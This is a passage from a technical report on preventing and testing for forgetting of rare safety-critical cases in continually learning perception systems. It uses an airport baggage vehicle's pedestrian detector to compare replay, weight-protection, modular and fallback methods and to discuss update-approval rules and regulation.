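Reservoir sampling, a standard alternative, keeps a uniform random sample of all past examples. Once a memory of m examples is full, the nth example has probability m/n of replacing a stored example chosen at random. After a year, the vehicle has had about 365,000 encounters, three or four of them with people lying down, and each has a 2.7% chance of still being in memory. The chance that the memory holds none of these rare encounters is again about 90%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a memory of about 300,000 examples.

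*Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (Kim, Jeong and Kim, 2020) measured the effect on a network that learned to recognise 70 kinds of object in photographs, in four stages. Common kinds had more than 900 training examples and rare kinds fewer than 200. The table shows forgetting, on a scale where a network with no remedy scores 100, and the final F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct.

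| Method | Forgetting, common kinds | Forgetting, rare kinds | Final F1, common kinds | Final F1, rare kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changing important weights | 24.2 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 7.5 |
| Reservoir sampling | 15.0 | 55.6 | 67.0 | 14.5 |
| Memory with quotas for each kind | 22.0 | 26.2 | 65.4 | 34.5 |

Reservoir sampling was best for common kinds of object, so it could easily have had the best overall score. On a second set of photographs, its forgetting scores were 33.6 for common kinds and 96.5 for rare ones. Storing all the data would not have solved the problem either. A network trained in one shuffled pass through all the first set's data reached an F1 score of only 12.7 on the rare kinds, because common objects still dominated its training.

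### Reserving places for rare cases

The method with quotas gives class i a share of the memory that depends on nᵢ, the number of examples of it so far:

share of class i = nᵢ^ρ / (sum of nⱼ^ρ over all classes)

The shares match the frequencies in the data when ρ is 1 and are equal when ρ is 0. If the vehicle divided its 10,000 places between people lying down and everything else, people lying down would get 0.1 of a place at ρ = 1, about 32 places at ρ = 0.5, and 5,000 at ρ = 0. Even 32 places would hold nearly nine years of one vehicle's encounters with people lying down. Kim and colleagues got their best results with ρ close to 0.

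Chrysakis and Moens's class-balancing reservoir sampling needs no such setting. Once the memory is full, a new example from a small class replaces a random example from the largest class. A class that is or has ever been the largest can't grow, so its new examples can replace only its own old ones. With m places and k classes, the method never discards an example from a class that has had fewer than m/k examples. With 10,000 places and ten classes, the vehicle would keep its first 999 examples of people lying down, if it recorded them as a separate class.

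In the experiments, the largest classes had 100 times as many examples as the smallest. On a set of ten kinds of object, with room in memory for 1,000 examples, the final accuracy was 73.4% with class balancing and 54.7% with reservoir sampling. Without replay it was 10%, no better than guessing. Chrysakis and Moens also tried drawing stored examples of small classes more often, which can't make up for examples that the memory no longer holds. This raised the accuracy of reservoir sampling by only two or three points at this memory size.

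Class balancing can make rare cases less likely to be stored if the labels are too broad. *D-CBRS* (2022) points out that it implicitly treats every example of a class as equally informative. About 400 of the vehicle's 1,000 daily encounters are with people, so if "person" is a single class, one in 40,000 of its examples shows somebody lying down. The class gets 1,000 of the 10,000 places in memory, and the chance that at least one of them holds such an example is about 2.5%. With plain reservoir sampling, it would be nearly 10%. A tester should therefore check which labels the memory balances and count the stored examples of each rare critical situation.

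Methods that don't use labels avoid this problem, but they can be less accurate and slower. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) describes a method that keeps examples whose gradients point in different directions. It improved on reservoir sampling by up to 15% when some tasks had few examples. But when Chrysakis and Moens tested it on 100 kinds of object, its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 28.1% for reservoir sampling and 40.2% for class balancing, and it took about ten times as long per batch as either.

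The simplest solution for the airport is to keep every rare critical situation permanently in a separate store and reserve a fixed share of each day's training for examples from it. If the system replayed one stored example after every 100 encounters, it would see the 22 examples needed to repair the earlier two-weight model in just over two days instead of about six years.

### Few examples, many repetitions

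The separate store would still contain only three or four real examples from one vehicle's first year. Suppose the detector replays one stored example per encounter and a tenth of these replays are of people lying down. With four stored images, it would train on each one about 9,000 times a year. It could easily memorise the jackets and stretches of road in those four images and still get worse at recognising anyone else lying down.

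Training on altered copies of rare images can help. In *VLM-C4L*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors on small sets of driving images with glare or fog. Adding rotated, rescaled and flipped copies raised one detector's score (average precision, out of 100) from 20.4 to 29.7 in glare and from 22.4 to 27.3 in fog. A second detector's score rose from 18.3 to 27.6 in glare but fell from 34.5 to 31.5 on ordinary driving. Flipping an image doesn't change the person's clothes, so the airport would still need new staged scenes.

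Replaying rare cases too often can cause false alarms. In this example, people lying down make up 5% of everything the detector trains on, 5,000 times their real share. A network that learns those proportions will too often classify a dark tarpaulin as a person. The accuracy figures for balanced memories don't show this problem, because the test sets had equal or nearly equal numbers of each class. At the airport, developers would have to include harmless look-alikes in the replay and perhaps raise the alarm threshold.

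*VLM-C4L* also shows that the size of the memory affects how well a system learns new things. Its detectors learned glare and fog as new conditions while replaying a core set of ordinary driving images, so the risk was that they would forget ordinary driving. With 10,000 core images, one detector's score rose from 14.6 to 32.5 in glare and from 16.7 to 30.7 in fog, while its score on ordinary driving fell by 1.7 points. Compared with that set, 3,000 images protected ordinary driving less, while 20,000 protected it more but lowered the scores in glare and fog. Hu and colleagues also froze part of each network, so replay may not be the only reason the loss was small.

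Their rule for adding new images to the core set would be risky at the airport. It makes several altered copies of an image and keeps the image if the network's answers vary enough. If the network mistakes a person in a dark cape for a suitcase in every copy, the image gets an uncertainty score of zero and stays out of the memory. Cases that a system gets wrong with full confidence have to come from incident reports, other sensors or people.

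Ghobrial and colleagues consider it inefficient to keep all the original training data on a vehicle with limited resources. A few thousand rare cases take up much less space, but pictures of an injured worker are sensitive, and the airport may have to delete them after a set time. Staged scenes with volunteers who have agreed to long-term storage avoid most of this problem.

### Protecting the weights that matter

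Elastic weight consolidation needs no old examples once it has worked out which weights matter. It adds a penalty to the loss on new data:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of Fⱼ × (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ is the current value of weight j, θⱼ* is its value in the old version, Fⱼ is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find Fⱼ, developers take the slope of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to weight j, square it, and average the squares over a set of old examples.

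That average gives little importance to weights that only rare cases use. In the two-weight model, with errors of variance 1, the importance of a weight is the average square of its input. Both the common and the rare case use w₁, so its importance is 1. Only the rare case uses w₂, so its importance is 0.00001 if one example in 100,000 is rare, and zero if the sample contains no rare examples.

Suppose weight decay pulls w₂ towards zero with a coefficient of 0.01, as in the earlier example, and λ is 1. Ignoring the occasional rare example in service, w₂ settles where the two pulls balance:

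w₂ / w₂* = λF₂ / (λF₂ + 0.01)

Estimating importance from the routine mix leaves w₂ at 0.1% of its original value, whereas estimating it from rare cases alone gives F₂ = 1 and keeps w₂ at 99%. Developers should therefore estimate importance separately for each rare critical situation and protect any weight that matters to at least one of them.

Even with good importance values, the penalty can prevent the system from learning weights that work for both cases. If the routine target moves from 1 to 2, the penalty with λ at 1 makes w₁ settle at 1.5. The routine output is then 0.5 too low and the rare output 0.5 too high, although weights of 2 and −2 would get both right. The system misses that solution because the penalty treats each weight separately and doesn't account for the need to move w₁ and w₂ together. Storing this information for every pair would be impractical, since a million weights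 make about half a trillion pairs.

The calculation can also give too little protection to cases that the system knows well. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the slope almost vanishes when a network assigns a high probability to the right answer. For the correct class's score, the squared slope is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0001 when p is 99%. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that researchers rarely describe how they calculate importance, that published implementations differ, and that the most common one relies on especially crude approximations. A tester therefore learns little from being told that a system uses elastic weight consolidation, unless the formula and data used to calculate importance are also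 given.

Developers also need to switch the method on before the detector forgets people lying down, or the method will protect the damaged weights. Ghobrial and colleagues avoid this by starting every retraining run from the original model and training on all the new cases collected so far. They found that λ and the learning rate have to be tuned together, because a large λ can make the update steps so big that training becomes unstable and the network forgets catastrophically.

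They also set a minimum accuracy of 90%, 95% or 98% for each original class, depending on the trial, and tuned the training to meet it. This is a good idea, but they would accept some loss on tasks unrelated to the place where the system is working. A rare critical situation can easily look unrelated to daily work, so it needs its own minimum.

Computing time is another obstacle, because this kind of method has to go through all the data again after each new task. Hu and colleagues put the time at 48 to 72 hours on eight graphics processors for a large driving data set. That would be tolerable for periodic retraining but far too slow to repeat after every encounter. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation also had the lowest final score on rare kinds of object.

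### Keeping the old system and adding to it

Developers can also freeze the old network and put all new learning into added parts. Mao and colleagues did this with a driving model that answers questions about images. One added part selects learned prompts to suit the question. Another contains several small modules for different conditions, such as dense city traffic or bad weather, and a routing network that sets how much each one contributes.

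| Version of the model | Traffic-question score | Rare-object score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on driving data | 28.7 | 36.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 35.4 | 23.6 | 64.3% |
| Frozen model with routed modules | 35.0 | 27.4 | 74.4% |
| Frozen model with routed modules and learned prompts | 41.0 | 29.0 | 79.0% |

The frozen versions kept every original weight, so their decline on rare objects must come from how the added parts change the output. Switching those parts off reverses the decline by restoring the original model, but it also brings back that model's lower score on traffic questions.

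It is difficult to know when to switch. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, where a monitor predicts a car's next few positions to warn of collisions. In one of their simulations, a small car drove round a square of corridors with some of its laser readings missing. They fine-tuned the predictor on the stretches where it had made large errors. In an example run, the new predictor did better on the hard parts of the course but lost what it had learned about the rest.

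Their solution keeps both predictors. It groups the high-error stretches by similarity, trains a new predictor for each group, and always uses the predictor whose training data best match the car's recent path. With five of the 21 laser readings missing, this reduced the average position error from 0.103 to 0.081, compared with 0.052 under normal conditions. The monitor then warned of 94% of collisions instead of 56%, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 92% to 76%.

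Selection worked there because the car's recent path was a good guide to which predictor to use. The vehicle's detector would have to choose a module based on an image, and a router trained on routine images could send an image of a person in a dark cape to the module for cable covers. Adding modules also makes a system larger, and Hu and colleagues found that handling several unusual conditions this way could increase a model's size by more than half.

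The airport could avoid routing by running the approved detector and the learning one together and stopping the vehicle if either reports a person. If the approved detector misses 2% of people lying down and the learning one currently misses 50%, the pair can't miss more than 2%. However, the vehicle would also stop for every rubber cable cover that the approved detector mistakes for an obstacle, which is the problem the learning was meant to fix. As a compromise, the approved detector could stop the vehicle only when it is highly confident that it sees a person. Testers would then have to check that it is that confident when the person is wearing dark clothing.

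### Supplying the cases that service doesn't

Developers can create examples for replay. In simulated rehearsal, the system regularly trains on artificial versions of rare critical situations. The airport could place images of people lying down in recorded scenes from its own roads, varying the clothing, light and weather. A simulator can produce thousands of these scenes overnight, but the detector may learn to recognise the artificial figures by their edges or shadows, so developers also need to include some real staged scenes.

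Fleets can also collect the cases in which the system needed help. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, did this with the planning software of autonomous buses on fixed city routes. They recorded the moments when a safety driver took over and replayed them in a simulator. After removing takeovers unrelated to the planner, they had 756 cases in which the planner consistently failed.

They then made variations of each case. Safe variants changed the bus's position or speed slightly, or removed traffic that didn't affect its decision. Unsafe ones might put a braking vehicle ahead of the bus or push the bus towards a collision. The planner trained to imitate the drivers' corrections and to represent the safe and unsafe variants differently, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous behaviour. The researchers tested it in simulation on more than 2,500 takeover scenarios:

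| Training | Overall score | Scenarios without a collision | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 44.6 | 94.6% | 41.1 |
| Takeover cases only | 51.5 | 94.5% | 44.5 |
| Takeover cases and safe variants | 51.2 | 94.1% | 37.7 |
| Full method, with safe and unsafe variants | 69.7 | 96.5% | 75.4 |

Training on the takeovers alone raised the overall score without reducing collisions, and adding only safe variants didn't help. The full method did much better, though the size of the gain is unclear from the paper's summary. The summary gives an improvement of 48.6%, but the scores in the table work out to 56% over the original planner and 35% over training on takeovers alone.

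Two omissions matter more to a tester. Yang and colleagues report results only for takeover scenarios, so the planner could have become worse at ordinary driving or at rare situations it used to handle. Their procedure for releasing updates includes a check on normal driving, but they report no scores from it. They also don't state whether the 756 training cases were separate from the 2,500 test scenarios.

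A more basic limit of using takeovers to remedy forgetting is that a case enters the training data only after the system has failed and somebody has noticed, whereas replay can protect a skill the system still has. The baggage vehicle has no driver to take over, but each stop triggered by its laser scanner could serve the same purpose as a takeover if the detector had reported a clear road.

### Comparing the methods

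| Method | What developers must store | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recent or random examples | A sample of past data | Common cases | The sample contains no rare cases |
| Replay with reserved places | Labelled rare cases | The situations on the list | Broad labels hide rare cases; the system memorises a few examples; false alarms increase |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Old weights and an importance value for each | Weights that the old data show to be important | Routine data give rare-case weights almost no importance; a strong penalty prevents learning |
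| Frozen model with added modules | The old model, the modules and a router | The old model's weights | The modules change its answers; the router picks the wrong one |
| Old and new models together | Both complete models | Anything the old model still handles | The wrong model takes control, or old false alarms return |
| Simulated rehearsal | A simulator or a way to generate images | Situations that developers thought to simulate | The system learns features of the simulation |
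| Learning from takeovers | Recordings from before and after each takeover | Failures that somebody noticed | It acts only after a failure, and silent failures never enter the data |

For the baggage vehicle, replay with reserved places is the best starting point, with staged and simulated scenes to offset the shortage of real ones. Running the approved detector alongside is a useful second safeguard because its weights can't change. Elastic weight consolidation makes more sense as an addition than as the only protection, unless the airport can't keep any images.

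### Testing whether a remedy works

A good score after a remedy proves little by itself, since the detector might not have forgotten anything that month even without it. Developers should run two learning copies of the same version through the same logged encounters, one with the remedy and one without. Suppose the starting version recognises the person in 98 of 100 fresh test scenes. If the copy without the remedy ends at 71 and the copy with it at 93, the remedy prevented 22 of the 27 points of loss. Repeating the run with the encounters in several orders would show how much of that difference was luck.

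The tester also has to check that the detector still learns. A very strong penalty on changing weights gives perfect retention because it stops the system from changing at all. If both copies learn to ignore the rubber cable covers, and the copy with the remedy raises no more false alarms on tarpaulins and bags than the other, the improvement is probably real. If the copy with the remedy gets every stored scene right but does no better than the other on new scenes, it has memorised its examples.

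A case that developers use for rehearsal can't also serve as an independent test case. This applies to stored examples, simulated examples and variants of either, as well as to cases used to calculate importance values, train a router or choose the strength of a penalty.

When scenes are scarce, the rule means that using some for rehearsal weakens the test. If the airport has 100 independent scenes and keeps them all for testing, a perfect score rules out a failure rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. If it gives half of them to the developers for rehearsal, a perfect score on the other 50 rules out only a rate above about 6%. To get back to 3%, the airport would have to stage 50 new scenes.

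## Deciding whether an updated system may stay in service

After each round of tests, somebody at the airport has to decide what the vehicles may do next. The five main choices each need different evidence.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Evidence needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the update | Every required situation stays above its minimum and close to earlier versions | Case-by-case results for a frozen copy of the update | The results cover only that version |
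| Restrict use | The system fails only in conditions that people can recognise and avoid | Results showing where competence ends, and checks that staff keep to the limit | The system gets even less practice in those conditions |
| Return to the last approved version | Learning caused the loss, and the old version still copes with present conditions | The old version's results on new recordings as well as old ones | Useful learning goes too |
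| Hand over to a fallback | Nobody can show that any available version is safe enough | Separate tests of the fallback and of the switch to it | Service slows down or stops |
| Stop learning in service | Losses keep recurring, or testing can't keep pace | A passing result for the version to be frozen | The system can't adapt, and lost abilities stay lost |

The airport would often combine two of these, for example by restoring an old version and freezing it until the developers have found the cause of the loss.

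Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that a restriction can sometimes keep a system's safety case valid without any change to the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the detector fails mainly on wet nights, dispatchers can send out a human-driven tractor on those nights. If it fails on people in dark clothing, a restriction won't help much, because nobody knows what a collapsed worker will be wearing.

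An old version needs to be tested again under current conditions before it goes back into service. Suppose the version from day 120 recognised 97 of 100 people in recordings from that time, and the airport has since put up new floodlights. If it recognises only 80 of 100 people under the new lights, restoring it would replace one fault with another.

The Safety Critical Systems Club considers returning to the "last known good" configuration the best response to many failed updates, but possibly not to one meant to correct a serious flaw. It therefore wants every system to have a safe state in which it can remain for a considerable time. This state must be chosen carefully, because stopping is not safe everywhere. For example, it is unsafe for a self-driving car to stop on a level crossing or for a baggage vehicle to stop where aircraft taxi.

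### A minimum for every situation

The Club's 2022 guidance has two objectives for systems that change after release. The first, ARC3-1, is that inappropriate or unauthorised changes do not occur. Its examples of an inappropriate change include an unintended loss of performance in rare situations. The second, ARC3-2, is that the system behaves appropriately before, during and after a change. The wording to check for compliance is in the newer edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, which the Club published in February 2024.

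The Club suggests listing common situations, setting a minimum level of performance for each, and accepting an update only if it meets every minimum. It admits that a suitable list will be harder to draw up in many fields than in aviation, which people understand well. For rare situations, it expects that developers will need a structured argument that an update's benefit in common situations outweighs the possible harm in rare ones.

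This gives developers too much discretion. A rare-case test set can provide evidence about rare critical situations, so the airport can set minimums for those too. It would then need the balancing argument only for losses that leave performance above the minimum.

The guidance also has a gap for online learning. For systems that change through a deliberate act, such as loading new weights, the Club describes tests to run before the update. For online learning, it suggests safeguards inside the learning process, such as penalising risk or having the system ask for help. It considers the idea of an unauthorised change irrelevant to online learning, because the original release already covers the learning mechanism. On that reading, the detector could change 1,000 times a day without anyone approving any of the changes. To apply the minimums, the airport would have to let a separate copy learn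 and put that copy in control only after it had passed.

### Ten scrapes against a missed person

Suppose an update would prevent ten minor scrapes a year per vehicle but raise the chance of missing a person lying down from 2% to 3%. One vehicle encounters 3.65 such people a year, so it would miss an extra 0.0365 people a year, or one every 27 years. With the update, a hundred vehicles would have 1,000 fewer scrapes a year but miss between three and four more people.

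With a weighted average, the decision depends on how many scrapes are as bad as one missed person. The break-even weight is 10/0.0365, or about 274 scrapes per missed person. The airport would accept the update at a weight of 100 and reject it at 1,000. Even at 1,000, an update with the same effect on people would pass if it prevented 40 scrapes a year instead of ten. A large enough gain in routine work can always make up for a loss elsewhere.

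Setting a minimum for each situation prevents gains elsewhere from making up for a result below that minimum. If the detector has to recognise at least 98% of people lying down, an update that recognises 97% fails, however many scrapes it prevents. But performance can still fall as long as it stays above the minimum. With a minimum of 95%, a fall from 99% to 96% would pass, so the airport also needs a limit on how much performance may fall in each situation.

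The test has to include enough cases to support the rule. To show with 95% confidence that it recognises at least 98% of people, the detector would have to pass 149 independent cases without a failure. Reliably telling a 2% miss rate from a 3% one would take about 1,400 cases.

If both versions meet the minimum, there may still be a trade-off between them. The first question is whether it can be avoided. If most scrapes happen in the parking bays, the vehicle could use the updated detector there at walking pace and the approved one on the road. If the update prevented ten broken legs a year instead of ten scrapes, rejecting it could do more harm than accepting it, and the airport might reasonably accept it with a lower speed limit.

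Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for arguments about systems that change and for "argument defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an argument. Here, a defeater might be that the scrapes were counted in a dry summer, or that nobody in the test scenes wore a rain cape.

### Showing that an update is safe enough

A small test can easily fail to detect a loss, and people may then treat the update as safe. Suppose the airport allows a loss of up to two percentage points on people in dark clothing and runs both versions on the same 300 independent cases. The update misses nine people whom the old version recognised, and recognises six whom the old version missed. The measured loss is one point, but with 95% confidence the airport can rule out only losses above 3.1 points, so the true loss may still exceed its limit.

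Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated three rules that would treat this result differently. In their simulation, an update could be at most two points worse in each of 32 situations, with 512 test cases per situation. The update's true performance was 2.2 points worse in one situation, so every acceptance was a mistake.

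| Rule for accepting an update | Decision in the airport example | Harmful updates accepted in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The measured loss is within the limit | Accept | 40.9% |
| The test has not shown a loss above the limit | Accept | 99.7% |
| The test has shown that any loss is within the limit | Reject | 2.6% |

The violation was tiny, so one wrong acceptance would have done little damage. But the middle rule creates a bad incentive, because a smaller or noisier test makes an update easier to approve. Checking more situations also made the rule worse, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted it to avoid false alarms across all 32, which made a real loss harder to detect.

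The strictest rule needs no such adjustment, because an update has to pass in every situation, but it rejects many good updates. At the same rates of disagreement, the airport would need about 1,350 cases instead of 300 to show that the loss was within two points. In an experiment with real handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, and every proposed update failed, so the old model stayed in place even when further training had improved average accuracy.

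When an update fails, the developers can repair it and test it again, but they need new test cases or a plan for repeated testing that they set in advance. Otherwise an unsafe update will eventually pass by luck.

### Approval drift

Small permitted losses can add up if each update only has to match the version before it. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep", after a similar problem in drug trials.

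Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients identified) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). An update could be approved if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version over 50 runs.

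| What each update had to match | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed a loss of about seven points in the first simulation, although each approved update had looked acceptable. Comparing each update with the original version prevented nearly all of that loss, but kept only about half of the ten-point gain in the second simulation. Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both simulations. That policy also limited the total chance of wrong approvals, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole difference.

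The airport could apply this to each situation. Suppose the original detector recognised 92% of people in dark clothing, a later approved version reached 97%, and the newest update recognises 91%. The update is one percentage point below the original but six below the best approved version. The best of several old scores is probably too high because of luck, so testers should rerun the version that achieved it on the same new cases as the update.

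Requiring each update to match every approved version delays good updates. In a simulation with large improvements, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under this rule and 77.1% when updates had to match only the latest approved version. A safety regulator would probably accept that delay.

The method works less well when the patients change. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, comparing each update with every approved version ended at 63.3% sensitivity, while never updating ended at 77.3%. Updates that were worse on average had looked better when they were approved. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. At the airport, a version that is good in snow could be approved in January and then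 do badly in July. A fixed set of staged scenes from every season avoids this problem for the situations it covers, so it is better to test updates on those scenes than on last month's service data.

Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, which is to limit the total loss from all updates combined.

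### Monitors, switches and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks a system while it is running. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes running a learned component alongside a simple conventional program that is always safe but may perform poorly. A safety switch selects which one controls the output. Engineers can then focus much of their assurance work on the conventional program and the switch, which are easier to verify than a neural network.

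The vehicle's laser scanner could be part of such a fallback, but it needs tests on the same rare cases as the detector. A beam 40 centimetres above the road could pass over a person lying flat. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people lying down and the scanner misses 10%. If their failures are independent, both will miss 0.2% of them. If the scanner misses everyone the detector misses, both will miss 2%, and the scanner adds no protection.

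The monitor must also detect when to switch. Picardi and colleagues explain that important changes in images are hard to detect, and that the right answer is often unavailable during operation. They suggest several indirect checks. A moisture sensor can warn of fog in which a camera is known to perform badly. A fault may be indicated if a detected pedestrian vanishes between two video frames, or if the system reports a 30 mph sign on a British motorway. The system can also count how often it reports each kind of object.

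Counting reports works badly for rare cases. A healthy detector on one vehicle would report a person lying down about once in 100 days, so the airport would have to wait about 300 days before the absence of reports became significant at the 5% level. A fleet of a hundred vehicles running the same version would need only about three days.

A better way to monitor forgetting is to run a frozen copy of the approved detector alongside the current one, without letting the copy control the vehicle. Staff can then review the encounters on which the two disagree. If a vehicle has 1,000 encounters a day and the detectors disagree on 0.5% of them, staff would have five recordings to review per vehicle each day. The review would reveal a person whom the approved version recognises and the current one misses, but not a person whom both miss.

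*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) relies on the fact that two versions' error rates can't differ by more than the rate at which their answers differ. If the versions disagree rarely enough, an operator can approve the update without labelling any data, and 56% of the harmless updates in Balachandran's experiments passed this way. An overall limit would be dangerous for rare critical situations. If the airport allowed the error rate to rise by 0.1 percentage points and the two versions disagreed on 0.05% of encounters, the update would pass automatically. Yet people lying down make up only 0.001% of encounters, so the update could miss every one of them. Balachandran's method can give separate verdicts for groups of cases, and the airport would need one for people lying down.

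### The carrier-deck study

Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, combined monitoring with retraining in service. They work for the US Navy and want software that can automatically track what is on the decks of aircraft carriers. Their prototype works roughly as follows:

1. Several classifiers judge each image, and a manager program weighs their answers by how far it trusts each one.
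2. A monitor compares new images with the original training data and checks whether trust has fallen below a set limit. It also has a test set for detecting forgetting.
3. If trust is too low, a retraining program updates an active set of weights, while a reserved set stays as it is.
4. The updated weights replace the reserved set only if they meet the performance standards and the current weights either fail those standards or perform worse. Operators can also require human approval.
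5. If the system violates its specification, the monitor can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

This is a sensible design, but Goodman and colleagues tested it only on images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated. A classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees read every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining in service kept accuracy higher in trials with slow rotation but made no significant difference in trials with fast rotation. The digits turned by 10 degrees per step in the fast trials and by 5 to 20 degrees in the slow ones, so it isn't clear how much change the system can handle. Each result is an average of only three runs. The reported accuracy is for the incoming digits, so it doesn't show whether the retrained classifiers could still read the earlier ones.

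Live data have no labels, so the monitor could not measure accuracy directly and used confidence and similar scores instead. These scores correlated with accuracy in the experiments, but they could still fail in a rare, critical case such as a person in dark clothing.

After the vehicle has spent several weeks around rubber cable covers, low dark shapes are common in its images. A monitor that has adapted to those images would not flag a person under a dark rain cape as unusual, and the detector might be 96% confident that the person was a cover. In the navy prototype, images that the system labels confidently can also enter the data for later training, so this mistake could become a training example. Checking for pedestrians who vanish between frames wouldn't help either, because the detector would never have recognised the person as a pedestrian.

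More advanced monitors check a whole body of unlabelled data for signs of deterioration. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one designed to ignore harmless changes, though its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. If only one encounter in 100,000 involves a person, that encounter would hardly affect such a monitor. So the airport needs to run the rare-case test set on frozen copies even if its monitors work well.

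### Learning in service or periodic retraining

Porter and colleagues advised against online learning and preferred periodic retraining, partly because machines learned slowly. They cited the example of OpenAI's video-game-playing systems, which needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level that typically takes a person 10,000 hours.

One reason to let a system adapt in service is that a fixed model can do badly when conditions change. Goodman and colleagues argue that the conditions a system works in always differ from its training data, and their fixed classifier fell to 22% after a large change. In one of Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, the original model identified only 57% of ill patients, while every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95%.

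These results support updating a system, but periodic retraining does that too. Online learning has an advantage only when a system can't wait for retraining or can't send its data back. Electronic warfare may be such a case, as Haigh argues. But the navy prototype showed no significant gain in its fast trials, where quick adaptation should have mattered most. One experiment with digits can't settle the dispute, but advocates of online learning still have to show that it helps in such cases.

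Periodic retraining can also cause forgetting, so developers still need replay. In a stress test, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on all ten digits, then retrained it offline on only the digits 0 to 4. Its average accuracy across all ten fell from 94.8% to 73.0%.

Retesting after every retraining run takes a lot of resources, so Picardi and colleagues propose keeping the parts of a safety case that a change hasn't affected and redoing only the rest. They present this as a concept, and they acknowledge that even small changes in the training data can have unpredictable effects, so testers should always repeat the rare-case tests.

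Periodic retraining is the better choice for the airport. Obstacles there don't change so fast that a vehicle has to learn within the hour, and retraining can pool data from the few encounters that a hundred vehicles have with people lying down.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The US defence guidebooks of 2025 offer test teams non-binding guidance. The Department of Defense describes the one on AI-enabled systems as an initial release and plans to add more on reinforcement learning and risk management. The department accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and warns that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. A programme therefore has to justify its own acceptance rule for keeping an updated system in service.

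European aviation guidance has so far left the problem largely unaddressed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models frozen at approval and excludes online learning.

The EU AI Act allows for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the documentation for the first assessment. Balachandran notes that Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release in proportion to the risk, and that Article 12 requires logging. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so operators need to check which date applies to their system.

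US medical-device rules use a similar idea, the predetermined change control plan. In this plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will make them and show that the device remains safe and effective, and assesses their impact. Changes that follow an authorised plan don't need another marketing submission. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

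International guidance is less settled. The *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), was still a draft in April 2026. It has sections on monitoring, real-world performance and withdrawing devices from use.

The value of an authorised plan depends on the test it specifies. The FDA has called recommendations for evaluating performance under these plans an important next step, and it has a research project to develop methods for frequently updated algorithms. Until such methods are standard, a reviewer should check which earlier versions the manufacturer will compare each update with. A plan that compares each update only with the most recent earlier version would permit the seven-point loss in Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulation.
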